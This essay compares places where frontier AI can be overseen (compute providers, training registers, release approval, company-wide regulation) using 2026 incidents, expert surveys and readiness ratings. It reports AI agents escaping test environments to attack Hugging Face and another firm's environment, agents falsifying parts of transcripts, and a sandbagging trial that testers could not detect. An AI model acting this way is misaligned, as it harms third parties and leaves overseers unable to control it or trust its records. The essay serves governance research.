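In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Detecting the pattern meant recognising that many accounts served one purpose, much like finding a training run split among several compute providers.

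Anthropic said it had caught one of the three campaigns while the campaign was still running, before the developer released the model it was training. That gave Anthropic time to respond. Its classifiers for weapons-related content would have been little use, because most of the individual answers were not dangerous.

### What a compute provider would have seen

An identity check before the Hugging Face attack would have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI was a known and lawful customer. The model's size was not secret either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator might have learned from a compute threshold that the model existed, but not that its agents were breaking out of their test environment.

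Workload classification would have been equally uninformative. Even a perfect classifier would only have labelled the work in May as training and the work in July as running models. An agent uses much the same computation whether it is solving its assigned task or attacking another company.

Cloud companies can sometimes see network traffic as well as power use. But AI developers routinely download data from Hugging Face, so a provider would have had to know which connections OpenAI had forbidden its agents to make in order to recognise a problem. OpenAI could give a provider those rules and ask for alerts. The provider would then be running part of OpenAI's monitoring, which is a different job from checking customers.

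Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing environments, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to an environment belonging to a customer other than OpenAI (Doan and Anderson, *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*). Modal said that its platform remained secure. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs on a computing environment that the agents had used. Such records can help investigators work out what happened and who was responsible, even if nobody reads them in time to prevent the attack.

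A compute provider can also cut off a customer. In July this was unnecessary because OpenAI stopped the work itself, although it did not find and shut down one remaining version from the main model's family until 29 July. This power would matter more if a developer refused to stop, or if agents gained so much control that the developer's staff couldn't stop them.

In the espionage campaign, the compute provider's customer was Anthropic, not the spies. The spies' requests would have been a small part of the work on Anthropic's servers, and cutting off Anthropic would have cut off all its lawful customers too.

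### What the list leaves out

The table includes only incidents that someone found and disclosed, so "six of eight" is not an estimate of how often AI incidents begin before release. The Hugging Face attack prompted companies to search old test records, which is partly why so many cases from tests emerged within a few months. A similar search of customer records might have changed the six-of-eight proportion.

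There is also no usable denominator for comparing incident rates across stages. Anthropic's 141,006 runs come from one company's tests, and OpenAI says its review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. Neither figure can be compared with the number of customer requests, because a long test run involves much more activity than a single question. The table also doesn't show harm that a release gate prevented, since a dangerous model that a developer holds back may never cause an incident.

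The table includes no cases of undeclared developers or misuse of open-weight models. Their absence is not reassuring, because the listed cases came to light when a developer, tester or victim disclosed what was in their records. A secret developer would keep its records hidden, and an open-weight model may leave no records outside the user's machine. The table is therefore most informative about models that act outside their instructions and about misuse of hosted models.

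Developers also wrote most of the evidence. METR's report is a partial exception, but OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also acknowledges that, when making judgements during editing, it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

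Even the original records may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. An assessor who received only transcripts would need a way to compare them with those logs.

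## Expert surveys, readiness ratings and the main positions

Incident records can't show how well untried measures such as a compulsory register of training runs would work, so researchers have asked experts for their opinions. All the opinions below date from before the incidents of 2026.

### Three surveys of experts

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 people they regarded as leading experts to take a survey, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). About half of the 51 worked at AI companies. Respondents scored 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These scores aren't quite judgments of whether a measure would work.

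Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked more directly about effectiveness. They approached 303 experts in August 2024, and 76 completed the survey. Respondents judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

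| Oversight point | Measure | Schuett and colleagues: mean score | Uuk and colleagues: share who agreed it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | None included | – | – |
| Training run | Register large runs with a government body | 1.1 | Not among the eight priority measures |
| Internal deployment | Treat internal use like external use | 1.0 | Not included |
| Release gate | Risk assessment before release | 1.9 | 70–86% |
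| Release gate | Audit by outsiders before release | 1.8 | 62–87% |
| After release | Monitor use (Schuett) or filter inputs and outputs (Uuk) | 1.7 | 51–84% |
| After release | Report incidents | 1.7 | 70–91% |

Experts in both surveys favoured checks at release and afterwards over a register of training runs. But the register's score of 1.1 still means they somewhat agreed with it. Schuett and colleagues suspect that some respondents were unsure which government body would keep the register, because the statement didn't specify one. Neither survey covered checks by compute providers, so the register's lower score doesn't show what experts think of those checks.

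Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. These assumptions leave out much of what determines a detection rate. Even skilled testers did no better than chance in the sandbagging trial, and a respondent who followed the instructions would have ignored the possibility of such a failure when rating audits.

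Both groups of researchers chose experts partly through their own knowledge of the field. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. In the 2024 survey, people from industry made up 17 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of those who finished. At least three people are named as participants in both surveys, so the two samples aren't fully independent. In the 2023 survey, respondents disagreed in only 4.5 per cent of ratings, so the results are a weak guide to which measures should come first.

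The low score for internal deployment may also be out of date. Six of the eight incidents compared earlier began before release, and experts who know about them might now rate that measure higher.

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks. It ran over three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Governance bodies and developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Infrastructure providers, which include cloud companies and data suppliers, received comparatively low ratings.

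That result is weak evidence against overseeing compute providers. The researchers defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a low rating could mean that a provider can do little about a risk or only that addressing it isn't the provider's job. Overseeing providers can be useful even if they aren't to blame. Many of the 24 risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, also have little to do with who rents chips.

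### What a readiness rating leaves out

In September 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 controls on running models, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division. For 15 of them, a technical component was already in commercial use. These included usage meters, output filters, request limits and procedures for suspending a customer. He expected two more within about three years and thought another two needed five to ten years of research. He considered the last one, measuring the energy used by each request as a means of oversight, speculative.

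A component can earn the top rating without working well as oversight. For example, Ansari counts reports on capability tests as ready, although the developer writes them and no independent party confirms the results. OpenAI planned to close its Evals platform, one of the services he cites for this control, on 30 November 2026. Another control records the region to which a company routed a request, but doesn't prove which chips processed it. The scale doesn't measure detection rates or false alarms, and the ratings don't apply to open-weight models on private machines.

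Ansari addressed part of this gap by judging each control against 12 kinds of adversary. He rated 13 of the 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources and three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a highly capable state that runs the AI service itself, he rated 17 inadequate and three partly effective, because almost all of them depend on the service's operator to cooperate.

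A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 controls. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This figure gives partial credit for near misses, and without that credit it is 0.53. The second rater checked only readiness, so the finding that no control is adequate against a state rests on Ansari's judgement alone, although the reasoning is persuasive.

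*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses governance across six dimensions, found it relatively weak in technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Ansari's readiness scale omits similar areas. Companies have many of the tools, but outsiders have few ways to confirm that the tools work.

### Compute first

Sastry and colleagues say that control over computing power can be used to see who is developing AI, direct resources towards beneficial work, and enforce rules. Their examples include an international register of chips, physical limits on connecting chips into large clusters, and a system that requires several parties to approve a risky training run. They present these as illustrations and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

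The best argument for starting with compute is that oversight there can work even against developers who refuse to cooperate, because they still need chips. Ansari's results support this indirectly, since the controls he reviewed fail when a hostile state operates the service. He also treats hardware control as the fallback for open-weight models that run without a company supervising them.

Critics can reply that the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Ansari estimates that it falls by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. Controlling large clusters would then delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

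Sastry and colleagues accept that technical progress limits their approach, but a delay could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare. The delay depends on the controls working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the main policy proposals assume hardware controls are technically feasible without showing that they are.

### Regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large AI developers as organisations. The rules would apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because these firms' products change too quickly for rules about each one.

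Their main reason is that the danger often doesn't lie in a single model. A powerful system may combine several models with other software and use a lot of computing power for each answer. A rule about the company would cover the whole system, as well as activities that a model test can't examine, such as how the company protects secret algorithms or watches for employees who might sabotage safety systems. It would also have covered the model that did most of the attacking in the Hugging Face incident, with no need to settle whether OpenAI had "deployed" it.

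A test based on a company's total spending also avoids some problems with measuring the cost of one model. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. DeepSeek used 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. A company spending test would also count research, failed runs and other models, so it would be more likely to cover a developer like DeepSeek.

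Entity-based regulation that covers developers according to their spending can miss a dangerous developer that spends little. A small firm could modify an open-weight model or train a cheap copy of a larger one, and a secret developer wouldn't declare its spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want entity-based regulation to be the only kind, so this gap is mainly a reason to combine it with other kinds.

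Rules about a company's procedures can also improve its documents without making its decisions safer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 12 developers a median score of 20 per cent for risk governance, with Anthropic highest at 49 per cent. Eight of the 12 scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Experts had endorsed both more than two years earlier, with mean scores of 1.4 and 1.3 in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, so voluntary adoption has been slow. A regulator could require the missing posts, but it would still need to check whether the people in them could stop a training run.

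### Check uses and strengthen society's defences

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) put most of the emphasis downstream. Because harm depends heavily on context, they would rely more on defences outside the model, such as email filters. Their broader aim, which they call resilience, is for society to be able to withstand and recover from harm even when it can't predict the source. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few hands, partly because the restrictions would be hard to enforce and partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

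A good defence works wherever the attack comes from, so this position is especially strong for open-weight models. If a DNA manufacturer refuses a dangerous order, it doesn't matter whether the customer used a hosted model, a private copy or a textbook. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can't exploit it in updated systems, even with a model no regulator knows about.

Many defences are poor today. Nearly all the DNA companies tested filled a disguised order, and most of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 didn't notice. Saeri and colleagues argue that action by deployers and users would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. Their argument is most convincing for a pathogen, which could spread faster than hospitals could respond. It is much less convincing for fraud, where banks can block payments and improve their checks after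 each attempt.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that rules on uses can burden every business that adopts AI and so discourage adoption. This objection applies to rules such as compulsory assessments for each use, but not to public spending on disease surveillance or software repairs, which would not burden ordinary users.

### Require approval before release

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to show that their systems are safe before selling them, as drug companies must. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules and employs Uuk, who led the 2024 survey. The federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is similar but weaker. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in government testing, but it would not require them to pass.

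If models needed approval, failing a test could block them. In a workshop survey that helped Uuk and colleagues prepare their list, one expert wrote that audits are useful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and can block models that fail. In the main survey, between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that limits set by a third party, with an immediate halt if a model crosses them, would reduce the four risks. The case for requiring approval is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's parameters.

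A veto would not improve the tests, however, and GPT-6 Astra's conflicting results showed that the choice of test could decide the outcome. Approval before release would also have done nothing about the internal models behind several of the 2026 incidents, and it might encourage companies to keep their most capable models in-house for longer. Supporters could respond by proposing approval during training as well, as in OpenAI's proposal for safety cases.

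### Disputes about facts and about dangers

Better measurements could settle some of these disagreements. Supporters and critics of compute controls differ over how fast training requirements will fall and how much a banned customer must pay for chips elsewhere, both of which researchers can track. The dispute between company-wide supervision and release approval depends partly on how often tests of the finished model miss something that the developer's own records show. Embedded assessors could begin to count such cases. The resilience position depends heavily on whether new models help defenders find and repair software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

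The likelihood of a disaster is also a factual question, but a much harder one to answer. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave an average estimate of 21.5 per cent for the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards were added. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the estimate fell to 12 per cent. The researchers didn't specify the safeguards, so we can't attribute the drop to oversight at any one point in the pipeline.

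People who agree on the facts can also fear different dangers. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts for their three greatest concerns, 27 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 24 per cent chose the concentration of power. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic may accept government control over chips and releases, while someone who fears concentrated power may reject the same controls, even if they work, because they give officials and a few large companies more say over who can build AI. Sastry and colleagues list this concentration of power among the risks of their own approach.

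People also disagree about whether, when the evidence is inconclusive, developers should have to prove a model is safe or regulators should have to prove it is dangerous. The first rule will keep some harmless models from being released, and the second will let some harmful ones out. More accurate tests would reduce both errors, but choosing a rule would still require deciding which error is worse.
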